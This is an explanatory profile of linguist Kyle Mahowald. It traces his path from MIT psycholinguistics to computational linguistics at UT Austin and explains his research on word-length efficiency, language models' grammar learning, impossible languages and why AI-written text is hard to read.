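# Kyle Mahowald: from psycholinguistics at MIT to computational linguistics at UT Austin

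## Who is Kyle Mahowald, and what path led to UT Austin?

Kyle Mahowald is a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) who studies what large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can reveal about human language. He earned his doctorate in 2016 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in a laboratory that ran experiments on human speakers. In his early research, he studied why languages have the words they do. Much of his later work is on how much grammar language models learn from text. He has also argued that skill with language differs from skill at thinking, in both people and AI.

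### The fields and the basic terms

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people produce, understand and learn language. A psycholinguist might time how long readers spend on a word, or ask a few dozen people which of two sentences sounds more natural. One of the field's standard findings is syntactic priming, which is people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard. Someone who has just heard "the girl gave the boy a book" becomes a little more likely to say "the man showed the guard a ticket" instead of "the man showed a ticket to the guard".

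Computational linguistics is the study of language using programs and large collections of text. It overlaps with natural language processing (NLP), the engineering discipline behind translation systems and chatbots. Many researchers, including Mahowald, publish in both.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text before it. After "I have to go home to walk my", a good model gives "dog" a high probability and "tarantula" almost none. To write text, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. The crudest models work by counting. A three-gram model, for instance, uses only the two preceding words and counts of how often each possible third word followed them in a large body of text. A large language model makes the same kind of prediction with a neural network trained on a vast amount of writing,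 and it can use thousands of preceding words.

### Harvard and Oxford

Mahowald came to experimental work late. He took an A.B. at Harvard in 2009 and then went to Oxford on a Marshall Scholarship, which the British government funds for American graduates, and completed an M.Phil. in general linguistics there in 2011. His academic adviser at Harvard was Daniel Donoghue, a scholar of Old English. His advisers at Oxford were Aditi Lahiri, who works on the sound structure of words, and Mary Dalrymple, who works on syntax, the study of how words combine into sentences. In the acknowledgments of his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and communicative pressures in natural language* (2016), Mahowald described his starting point as "a background in English literature and syntax".

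He was also building crosswords. *Think Inside the Boxes* (DeMotte, 2026), a profile for UT Austin's liberal arts magazine, reports that he spent the summer after his first year at Harvard as an intern to Will Shortz, the crossword editor of *The New York Times*, and that he has published 18 puzzles in the paper since 2004. Mahowald holds that a phrase of several words makes a good crossword answer only when it has some significance beyond its compositional meaning, the meaning that follows from its parts and how they combine. "Green card" would pass this test and "green paint" would not, though both are good English. A constructor therefore needs a sense of which phrases speakers know as units and which they put together as they speak, a distinction that also matters in Mahowald's research on constructions, the learned pairings of grammatical form and meaning.

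### MIT and the people there

At MIT, Mahowald joined the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences and the psycholinguistics laboratory of Edward Gibson, who supervised his thesis. His other main adviser was Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist who studies how the brain handles language. Mahowald credited the two with turning him from a student of literature and syntax into a "quantitative psycholinguistics bunny".

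Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist who considered Mahowald one of his first students, advised on much of the thesis. The first problem in the thesis came from a 2011 paper by Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Gibson on the link between a word's length and its predictability.

Two other mentors at MIT later became co-authors. Joshua Tenenbaum builds computational models of how people learn and reason, often from very little evidence. Nancy Kanwisher maps which parts of the human brain specialise in which mental tasks. Both co-wrote *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) with Mahowald and Fedorenko, which sets out the distinction between language skill and thinking.

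Richard Futrell was a fellow student in Gibson's laboratory and has collaborated with Mahowald ever since. He is now an associate professor of language science at the University of California, Irvine, where he uses information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, to explain features of human language. The two contributed equally to *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a long article on what language models mean for linguistics. It appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes contentious articles with other researchers' commentaries and a reply.

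Mahowald trained among people who built explicit statistical models and tested them on human speakers. This circle was not an early supporter of neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald, describing how few people foresaw the success of such systems, quote a 2011 article by Tenenbaum and colleagues, who objected that neural network models went against a strong consensus that thought requires symbols and structures. Mahowald came to large neural models later.

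### The thesis and the idea of surprisal

Mahowald submitted the thesis in May 2016 and received the degree in June. The first half of the thesis is about vocabulary. Mahowald argued that English would serve its speakers less well if someone randomly reassigned its existing words to different meanings, because the demands of thinking and communicating have shaped which words a language has.

The second half is about the field's own methods. Linguists who study syntax rely heavily on acceptability judgments, which are speakers' reports of whether a sentence sounds possible in their language. Often the speaker is the linguist who holds the theory at issue. Mahowald and his collaborators drew a random sample of such judgments from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal, and tested them on large groups of ordinary speakers. He and collaborators including Futrell also pooled 73 papers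 on syntactic priming, with the raw data for 45 of them, to see how far psychologists' experiments could be trusted. He has remained interested in the quality of evidence and has kept up a secondary line of research on quantitative methods in the behavioural sciences.

The quantity that ties the vocabulary work to everything later is surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word is in its context:

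surprisal = −log P(word | context)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(word | context) is the probability of the word given what came before it. A word that is certain to come next has a probability of 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, its surprisal is 0. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with a probability of one half carries 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. As the probability approaches zero, surprisal grows without limit. Mahowald illustrated the two ends of the scale with Shakespeare. The last word of "to be or not to be" is easy to predict, so its surprisal is close to 0. In "to be or not to kumquat", the last word has a very high, though finite, surprisal.

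Psycholinguists care about surprisal because it tracks what speakers and listeners do. People tend to pronounce "dog" faster at the end of "I have to go home to walk my dog" than at the end of "In the office I found a dog", where almost any noun could have come up and the listener needs more help. The measure comes from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. Linguists largely dropped this approach in the second half of the twentieth century, when Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative grammar, repeatedly argued against treating language as a communication system of Shannon's kind. Someone trained in syntax who took up surprisal was therefore adopting an approach that had divided linguists for decades.

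It also meant using a language model, because computing surprisal requires an estimate of the probabilities. In the thesis, Mahowald used a three-gram model based on counts from a Google collection of text. He averaged each word's surprisal over all its occurrences, using the two preceding words as context. A large language model gives the same quantity from far better probability estimates.

The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, because the sentence's probability is the product of each word's probability given the words before it, and logarithms turn products into sums. A model can therefore score whole sentences, but the scores depend on word frequency as well as grammar. Futrell and Mahowald give a pair of examples from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" has a probability of about 2 to the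 power of −49, or 49 bits of surprisal. The grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" has about 55 bits, which makes it some 64 times less probable, because its words are rarer. Researchers who use these scores to test a model's grammar have to design the comparison so that word frequency cancels out, and psycholinguists routinely control for such factors.

### Finance, Stanford and Santa Barbara

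After his doctorate, Mahowald worked for three years as an algorithm developer at Hudson River Trading, a firm that trades securities by computer. He then returned to academia as a postdoc at Stanford, where he worked with Dan Jurafsky, who holds positions in linguistics and computer science, and Dan McFarland of the Graduate School of Education.

Neural networks first appear in the record of his research at Stanford, where he belonged to the NLP group. He worked on how linguistic typology, the study of how the world's languages differ and what patterns they share, could help researchers understand neural models of language.

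His first faculty post was an assistant professorship in linguistics at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). His UCSB profile, *Kyle Mahowald*, shows his research changing direction. It opens by describing human language as "a robust communication and information-processing system" and lists studies of why words shorten, how a word's frequency relates to its sound, and how grammars make processing easier. It then describes his work at the time, which used those ideas and insights from linguistics to interpret large neural models by finding out what goes on inside them and why they produce the output they do.

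### UT Austin

Mahowald then moved to UT Austin. By 2023 classes there were discussing his work, and in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* he and his co-authors thanked the students of a linguistics seminar there that year. UT Austin's *Faculty* list for spring 2026 gives his rank as assistant professor of linguistics, usually the first step in an American academic career, though his role in the department is a little larger than that suggests. In October 2025 he was chairing the search committee for a new post in computational linguistics, according to the job notice on LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists.

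A small group in the department works in this area and runs a weekly research seminar under the name UT Austin Computational Linguistics. The group's other faculty members are Jessy Li and Kanishka Misra. Li, an associate professor with a second appointment in computer science, works on discourse, the structure of language beyond the single sentence. Misra, an assistant professor, studies how models generalise from what they have learned and what they represent about the meanings of words. The group says it wants to bring together researchers on topics where NLP and linguistics meet. In its one-line description of Mahowald's interests, it lists "linguistics and LLMs" first and psycholinguistics third, nearly the reverse of the order at Santa Barbara.

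He has also won a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds much of the country's basic research. The award supports early-career academics who do well at both research and teaching, with up to five years of funding. UT Austin's *Eleven UT Faculty Members Receive NSF CAREER Awards* (2025), a notice about a later group of winners, counts it among the foundation's highest honours for junior faculty. Mahowald had his by June 2024, when *Kyle Mahowald*, a speaker biography from the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), mentioned it alongside an Outstanding Paper Award from EMNLP, one of the main conferences in NLP. His talk that month was titled "Using Language Models for Linguistics".

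## What did the work on efficient communication find, in people and then in AI text?

The efficient communication hypothesis holds that people gradually shape a language through use so that it conveys meaning reliably with little effort. In his early research, Mahowald tested it on the length of words, their sounds and their order. In 2026 he returned to it to explain why AI-written text can be hard to read.

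### Why short words are short

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf showed in the 1930s that frequent words tend to be short. English speakers say "dog" far more often than "tarantula", so swapping the two names would make everyday speech take more effort. In 2011, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson found that a word's length follows its average surprisal, or unpredictability in context, more closely than it follows frequency. A rare word can still be predictable in context, as "amok" is after "run". An efficient code uses its shortest signals for the messages that carry the least information, and the 2011 result suggested that vocabularies have the same property.

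A correlation across a whole vocabulary can have other causes, though. Words like "the" and "of" are short and predictable, and the difference between them and ordinary nouns might produce the entire correlation. Mahowald, with Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, therefore looked at pairs such as "chimp" and "chimpanzee". Both are nouns with nearly the same meaning, so neither meaning nor grammatical class can explain a difference in how predictable they are.

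In a large collection of text, the long forms of 22 such pairs had a mean surprisal of 9.21 and the short forms 6.90. As predicted, the long form had higher surprisal in 18 of the pairs. Short forms also tend to be more frequent, which could alone explain the gap, so Mahowald and his collaborators estimated the difference for forms of equal frequency. The long form's surprisal was still 1.45 higher.

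Those figures describe where the words appear in text. To test whether speakers prefer the short form when the context makes the word predictable, the team asked 58 native English speakers to complete sentences with whichever form sounded more natural. One item, with the choices "math" and "mathematics", began "Bob was very bad at algebra, so he hated". Its neutral counterpart began "Bob introduced himself to me as someone who loved", which could end with almost any word. A separate group of 80 people, who were free to supply any word, produced one of the two forms 52.4% of the time after the predictive openings and 1.6% of the time after the neutral ones, so the contexts differed as intended.

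The 58 speakers picked the short form 67% of the time after predictive contexts and 56% after neutral ones, so they generally preferred it, and a predictive context added 11 percentage points. The sentences avoided stock phrases such as "final exam", so memory for set expressions probably doesn't explain the difference. Mahowald concluded that people adjust the length of their words as they speak, which goes a little beyond an experiment in which people judged written sentences. The result is still better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the context and the choices changed with it.

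Most short words are not clippings of longer ones, so Mahowald also tested invented words. He asked volunteers to write a story about creatures that emerge from a crashed spaceship, and gave them twelve names for the creatures, from two to twelve letters long (such as "bako" and "bamoparatofa"). People used the short names more. They introduced short names only slightly sooner than long ones, but were much more likely to reuse them. The first version asked for 2,000 words, which gave tired writers a reason to favour short ones, so he ran it again with a target of 10,000 characters and got the same pattern. He took this as a sign that short words are easier to remember and produce, and that reuse helps to make them frequent.

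### Sounds and word order

Zipf also expected frequent words to be easy to say. English speakers accept "drop", find "dwop" odd but possible, and rule out "dsop". Using Wikipedia text in 97 languages, with spelling as a stand-in for sound, Mahowald and his collaborators found that frequent words tend to consist of more probable sequences of letters and to have more neighbours (words that differ from them by a single sound or letter). The tendency is widespread but weak. In *The lexicon adapts to competing communicative pressures*, Keogh, Culbertson and Kirby (2026) note that the correlations in the published version rarely exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

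A related study compared the vocabularies of English, Dutch, German and French with artificial ones that a program generated from each language's sound patterns. The real words resembled one another more than chance predicted. Similar words are easy to mishear, but speakers pronounce words made of familiar sound sequences more quickly and accurately, and children tend to learn them earlier. Whether the clustering counts as efficient therefore depends on how one weighs the speaker's convenience against the listener's.

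Mahowald then moved from words to sentences, working with Futrell and Gibson. A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and its length is the distance between them. The word "down" is next to "turned" in "She turned down the job that her brother had offered her", but nine words after it in "She turned the job that her brother had offered her down", so the reader has to keep the verb in mind for longer. Gibson had argued since the late 1990s that long dependencies strain working memory. In 2015, the three reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that dependencies in 37 languages are shorter than in random baselines.

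### How far to trust the field's own data

In his thesis, Mahowald checked judgments from *Linguistic Inquiry* that each compared a supposedly acceptable sentence with a worse one. He and his collaborators had ordinary speakers rate the sentences in one experiment and choose between them in another. He concluded that many of the journal's standard judgments were flawed. But in most pairs, the speakers strongly preferred one sentence.

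That second fact lets linguists use small samples. If speakers nearly always strongly favor one answer, a handful of people who all agree are good evidence. Mahowald and his colleagues turned this into a procedure called SNAP Judgments (Small N Acceptability Paradigm), which combines a few new judgments with what the large survey had shown about judgments in general. The method is less useful for subtle cases where speakers disagree, which are often the ones theorists argue about.

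In their review of syntactic priming, Mahowald and his co-authors estimated the size of the effect and examined the papers' p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as significant. When no effect exists, the significant values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect makes them pile up near 0. If researchers had been p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until one gave a significant result, values would bunch just under 0.05. The values in the priming papers piled up near 0, with no sign of intense p-hacking. Many of the studies were severely underpowered, meaning that they had too few participants or sentences to detect the effects under study, and the thesis gives sample sizes for future work.

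### Would a monkey produce the same patterns?

In 1957 the psychologist George Miller illustrated an objection to Zipf by imagining a monkey hitting keys at random, with the space bar ending each "word". Each extra letter makes a particular string less likely, so a particular short string comes up more often than a particular long one. The monkey's frequent words would therefore be short, as they are in human languages, even though the monkey has nothing to communicate.

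Mahowald gave two answers in the thesis. In random typing, a word's frequency and its information content are the same quantity, so random typing cannot explain why word length follows information content more closely than frequency in real languages. The spaceship stories also depended on people storing and reusing words, which random typing does not involve.

In 2020 the linguists Caplan, Kodner and Yang strengthened the objection in *Miller's monkey updated*. They challenged a 2012 paper in which Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson had shown that short, frequent and easily pronounced words have more meanings than others, and had argued that this was hard to explain without a pressure for efficiency. Caplan and his co-authors wrote a program that builds words one sound at a time, according to how often each sound follows the previous two in English, Dutch or German. It then assigns meanings at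 random, with more going to the forms it has generated most often. The program includes no speaker, listener or measure of effort, yet its vocabularies showed every significant correlation reported in the 2012 paper.

Caplan and colleagues then ran a more elaborate version that started from the English vocabulary of 1900. The words it generated averaged 5.86 sounds, while the words English gained over the following century averaged 7.23. By the measures of the 2012 paper, English scored worse than a process with no communicative purpose. They called the apparent efficiency a "spandrel", a term from evolutionary biology for a trait that looks like an adaptation but is a by-product of something else.

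This is a serious problem for arguments that go straight from a correlation in a dictionary to a pressure for efficiency, including the 97-language study. It matters much less for the shortened-word study, which Caplan and colleagues mention only in passing, because nothing in a random generator corresponds to a person switching from "mathematics" to "math" when the sentence makes the word easy to guess. Caplan and colleagues say that their results do not rule out functional explanations in general, and they ask for a specific mechanism by which efficiency would shape a language. Their program also has a weakness, because it takes its sound patterns from real languages. If ease of speaking helped make some sequences common in those languages, the program reproduces that effect.

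A search for a reply from Gibson's circle turned up mostly work by other people. Trott and Bergen (2022), in *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, accepted that such studies need a proper baseline, and built one for six languages, including Japanese and Mandarin. They estimated how many meanings each word form should have from its sound pattern and length alone, and subtracted that from the actual number. Frequent words had fewer meanings than expected, which spares listeners the work of sorting them out. If languages favoured speakers, frequent words would have had more. So there may be a pressure for efficiency after all, but one that favours listeners rather than speakers, the side the 2012 paper had emphasised.

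Keogh and colleagues used a simulation to study why vocabularies cluster. Two artificial agents talked about 20 meanings over 4,000 rounds. When only ease of speaking mattered, the words grew more alike, often until a single word served for every meaning. The words stayed as different as they had been at the start when only ease of understanding mattered. With both pressures, the vocabulary became moderately clustered, as real ones are.

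Keogh and her co-authors tried the same thing with 180 people, who played a naming game in pairs. Each of two objects had one name that was easily confused with a name for the other object ("zun" and "zan") and one that was distinctive ("mig" and "tep"). When the confusable names were easier to type, nearly everybody used them. When the partner saw only the first letter, nearly everybody switched to the distinctive ones. Players who faced both difficulties fell in between overall, though many pairs never agreed on a system. The researchers had also predicted that these players would keep the easy name for the object that came up more often, as the 97-language result would suggest, but the difference was not significant. A follow-up with 56 people did show this effect, but it disappeared when they pooled the two experiments. Competing pressures can therefore produce clustering of roughly the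 right degree. The experiments don't show whether they did so in the history of English or Dutch, and the researchers, citing Caplan, acknowledge that their study may overstate the role of such pressures.

### What happens when the writer is an AI

If human language is fairly easy to process because people had to make themselves understood, text from a system trained for other purposes might be harder to process. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Thomas Hikaru Clark of New York University and Matias Martin and Mahowald of UT Austin tested this idea on recent language models. They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading.

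| Feature | Why it can slow a reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | The next word is hard to predict | "reader-patience budget" |
| Long dependencies | The reader must hold a word in memory | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" |
| Object relative clauses without "that" | The object comes before its verb, with no marker | "the job you hate" |
| Stacks of three or more nouns | It is unclear which noun modifies which | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
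| Verbs made from nouns | The reader must reclassify the word | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one | Subject and verb do not fit at first | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |

The nine main models were four versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each chatted about ten everyday topics with a simulated user, fixed bugs in five software projects, and wrote 70 school essays. Five smaller open models did some of the same tasks.

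One baseline for the feature counts was round-trip translation, in which a program translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This changes the wording but keeps the content roughly the same, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model could have expressed the content without it. Rare word sequences became less frequent for almost all the leading models in all three settings. Verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that" largely became rarer too. Relative clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out an optional word.

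Translation programs tend to flatten anyone's prose, so some of this drop would probably occur with human writing too. But text from the small Llama models changed much less when run through the same program, which suggests that this flattening isn't the full explanation.

The models' text was also compared with human text, using film subtitles for the chats, posts from the question site StackExchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 well-graded essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than people did. Most also used longer dependencies and more stacked nouns, and in conversation more relative clauses without "that". But the first two features were compared only with the student essays. A professional writer would probably also use rarer word sequences than a fourteen-year-old, so the comparison needs repeating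 with adult prose.

Clark and colleagues inferred how hard the text was for readers from earlier experiments on each feature, but didn't measure it directly. A reader may well have no trouble with "calendar it". The study also covered only English and a small number of topics and software projects.

They point to the later stages of training as the cause of the compression. Developers increasingly reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, which a computer can check without a human reading the text. Models also have limited space to work in, so dense wording helps, and nothing in this training rewards clarity. An earlier method, in which people rate a model's answers, is a less likely cause because it tends to reward longer ones.

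To see whether a pressure for brevity could have this effect, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Its reward was

reward = correct × well-formed − λ × length

The first two terms are 1 or 0, length is the number of tokens (words or word pieces), and λ sets how much each token costs. Every event had two equally correct phrasings, and in most cases one was a token shorter, as with "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". Some runs also included a second penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. In theory, training should then settle where

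log odds of the short form = original log odds + λΔ/β

with Δ the number of tokens saved. At the strongest setting with both penalties, λ was 0.1 and β was 0.04, so saving one token should multiply the odds of the short form by about 12.

The model used the short forms more often as λ rose. Without the second penalty, any length penalty made it leave out "that" over 98% of the time. Human speakers also leave the word out, but mostly when what follows is predictable, and they include it when it would help the listener. Mahowald had found the same pattern with "math" and "mathematics", but the length penalty removed it from the model's output.

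The habit carried over to phrases the model had not practised, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". Among four unrelated constructions, the model shifted in only one, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only when the second penalty was off. None of the training phrases involved inanimate subjects or verbs made from nouns, so the experiment does not explain these features, which are among the most conspicuous in AI prose.

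Clark and colleagues could not observe the leading models during training, so they looked at Olmo, an open model whose developers release versions from different stages. The effects were larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the raw model, and larger still in the version trained to reason. That fits their account, although other things also change between those stages. Newer models are not always denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on the difficult features, and in eight of them the gap was too large to be explained by the sample of conversations.

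## How did Mahowald come to study language models, and what has that work found about grammar?

Mahowald used a simple language model as a measuring tool in his thesis. He began studying neural language models at Stanford, and had made them the centre of his research by the time of his UCSB profile.

In an early study from 2021, Mahowald, Isabel Papadimitriou, Futrell and others examined multilingual BERT, a Google model trained on text in about a hundred languages. Languages differ in what they treat as a subject. English uses "she" in both "she slept" and "she saw him", but in ergative languages such as Basque, the one who sleeps takes the same form as the one who is seen. They found that the model represented subjects in a way that carried over between languages. Some subjects were also clearer than others in the model, with the subject of "saw" clearer than the subject of "slept" or of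 a passive verb. Futrell and Mahowald later noted that functional linguists had long described grammatical roles as graded.

### Learning "a beautiful five days" without seeing it

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" does not usually go with a plural noun. A large model accepts the phrase too, but it may have memorised examples from its enormous training text. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested this by controlling the text they trained their models on.

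Misra and Mahowald used BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, which is closer to what a person might encounter growing up. It contained 2,448 detectable examples of the construction, about 0.02% of all utterances. They trained small models from scratch on the full collection, and others on a version without those examples.

They then tested the models on 2,027 new sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score corrects for the word-frequency problem that makes raw probabilities misleading:

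score = (1/n) × log [P(phrase | preceding words) / P(phrase from word frequencies alone)]

Here n is the length of the phrase. Guessing would give a pass rate of 6.25%.

Models trained on the full collection passed about 70% of the items, and those that had seen no examples still passed 47%. Models that only counted sequences of two or four words scored 0%. In another version of the training text, Misra and Mahowald replaced every example with an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed only 37% of the items for that order, so they learned it less well than other models learned the real construction without seeing it.

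The knowledge had to come from other phrases, so the researchers removed likely candidates from the training text in turn. Expressions such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way" treat a plural quantity as a single thing. Removing them made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average, while removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect. The models also learned from a shallower pattern, in which adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Making the two equally frequent also hurt the models' performance. Removing an equally large random portion of text had a smaller effect.

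The result shows that a learner with no built-in grammar can pick up a rare pattern from more common, related ones, but it doesn't show that children learn the pattern this way. The tests covered the construction's form but not its meaning.

Misra and Mahowald got the idea of looking for such "keys" from Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford who also develops methods for tracing how neural networks produce their output. Potts had suggested that common comparatives like "happier than we are" might explain how people learn the rare construction in "surprising though it may be". Potts and Mahowald were already collaborating on a more contentious question.

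### Can a model learn an impossible language?

In *The New York Times* in 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that large language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They were arguing that a model would learn English no more readily than a language humans could not acquire. If so, we could learn nothing about English from the model's success with it. Futrell and Mahowald compare this argument to the standard complaint that Ptolemy's epicycles explained no planet's path because they could fit any path.

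There was very little experimental evidence for the charge. Julie Kallini, then a graduate student at Stanford, set out to test it with Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald and Potts in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They made artificial languages by altering the sentences of BabyLM in three ways.

| Family | One of its rules | What happens to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." |
|---|---|---|
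| Shuffle | Every second token moves to the end | "He his messy he . cleans very books lf" |
| Reverse | A marker, R, appears at a random point, and everything after it runs backwards | "He cleans his very messy books R . lf he" |
| Hop | The verb loses its ending, and a marker for singular (S) or plural appears four words later | "He clean his very messy bookshelf S ." |

GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf". Each family also had a control language close to normal English. For every language, the team trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch five times, each with a different random seed, or starting point.

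They first compared the models' perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2 to the power of (average surprisal per token, in bits)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. English had the lowest perplexity of the shuffle family throughout training, and sentences with their tokens in random order had the highest. Shuffling tokens within small windows raised perplexity less than shuffling within large ones. The reversed languages had perplexities much closer to their control's, and the hop languages differed from theirs only slightly.

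Perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide poor predictions of a single marker. The researchers therefore measured the surprisal of the hop markers in a second experiment. The models predicted the marker best in the control language, where it directly follows the verb ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf"). They did worse when it came four tokens later, and generally worst when it came four words later.

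The third experiment examined the models' internal activity. The researchers ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the plural version, and checked whether the model predicted the plural marker. This shows where in the network the information about number is at each stage. The models for all three hop languages had developed the same solution, carrying the information from the subject to the position just before the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% accuracy on this test sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

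The models learned to count, though less well than they learned the natural rule. This contradicts the claim that they learn possible and impossible languages equally well, but leaves open the weaker claim that they can learn languages no child could. The paper won one of seven best-paper awards at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Kallini and colleagues think the models do better with English because of information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together. This helps a system trained to predict the next token, and it seems to help people too. That fits Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson's finding that human languages keep grammatically related words close together.

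### The dispute over the comparison

A good objection also starts from locality. Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published it in *Computational Linguistics* in 2025. He argued in the preprint, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (Hunter, 2024), that the hop experiments tested the wrong contrast.

A constituent is a group of words that acts as a unit, such as "the dog in the corner". To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, English speakers move the third word to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark", they move the sixth. They move the "will" that belongs to the main clause, wherever it appears, so no rule of the form "move the nth word" works. Linguists hold that rules that connect words at a distance depend on constituents and never on counting.

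In the control language, the marker is right next to the verb. The models may therefore have struggled with the hop languages because the marker is farther from the verb, regardless of the rule that places it there. Hunter proposed comparing two languages that both move the marker. In one it follows the object ("He clean it S with a big red broom"), and in the other it follows the fourth word after the verb ("He clean it with a big S red broom"). He conceded that the first language, which depends on constituents, would be difficult to build automatically because linguists disagree about the structure of some sentences.

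This is a strong objection to the hop result, and the locality explanation strengthens it, since locality alone would make a distant marker harder to learn. The objection does not apply to the shuffled languages, which are enough to refute the charge in its absolute form. But few people would have expected random word order to be as learnable as English, so the shuffled languages are weaker evidence about where the human boundary lies.

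*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the ranking of the languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary and would need some principle, such as the number of linguistic rules each language breaks. Kallini and colleagues had acknowledged that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, and picked cases they thought nobody would dispute.

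Other teams have since extended the tests. Kallini and Potts (2025) write in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* that Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025, while Ziv and colleagues got more mixed results.

By December 2025, Kallini and Potts had moved from trying to settle the question with a single test to proposing a cycle of research. Linguists would collect clear cases of possible and impossible languages, train models on closely matched pairs, and work out which biases explain the results. They would then state exactly how each bias might correspond to something in people, and redesign the models to distinguish the two kinds of language better. For example, many current models can in effect recall long stretches of text perfectly, so limiting their memory might make them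 favour local patterns more, as people do. Kallini and Potts welcomed Hunter's language pairs as new material for this work.

### Do related sentences share machinery?

Misra and Mahowald had found that language models rely on common constructions to learn a rare one. Mahowald next examined, with Potts and UT Austin's Sasha Boguraev, whether a trained model uses the same parts to process related constructions. In "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the thing eaten comes early and leaves a gap after "ate". Linguists call these filler-gap constructions, and in many theories they share an underlying structure.

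Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven such constructions in Pythia, a family of open models. They used pairs like "I wonder who the man liked", after which a full stop is likely, and "I wonder if the man liked", after which the sentence needs a word like "him". The model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, or a vector. The researchers trained a procedure to find one direction, **a**, in that space that carried the difference between the two sentences. They then changed the activity for the second sentence, **b**, using the activity for the first, **s**:

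new activity = **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

This replaces the part of **b** that lies along **a** with the corresponding part of **s** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. If the model then predicts a full stop after "I wonder if the man liked", the direction carries information about the gap. The researchers could then test a direction learned from one construction on another.

The directions transferred between constructions, and did so significantly better than to two control tasks without gaps. Transfer was weaker between sentences about people and sentences about things, even within a single construction, although standard accounts of English treat that difference as irrelevant to the structure. Rarer constructions tended to gain more from the others' directions, as one would expect if a model develops good mechanisms for common sentences and reuses them for rare ones.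 One exception was relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked"), which were the most frequent of the seven constructions but helped the others little, perhaps because they differ from them in several grammatical respects.

Directions learned from single-clause sentences also carried over poorly to sentences with one clause inside another. Boguraev and colleagues could not tell whether the uneven transfer means the model captures human grammar imperfectly, or that these categories are fuzzy in people too. They tested only English sentences built from templates.

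### What should linguists make of this?

Futrell and Mahowald posted the first version of their *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article in January 2025. Its title adapts that of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. Potts had independently given a talk with a similar title and encouraged them to keep theirs. Futrell and Mahowald argue against both Chomsky and his allies, who consider language models irrelevant to linguistics, and those who think the models have made linguistic theory obsolete. Piantadosi, who had advised on Mahowald's thesis, argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language.

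Futrell and Mahowald counter the first camp with evidence that models learn real grammatical structure. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model has to favour "are" over "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. In such tests, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability every time for plural subjects and 79% of the time for singular ones. People choose correctly about 85% of the time.

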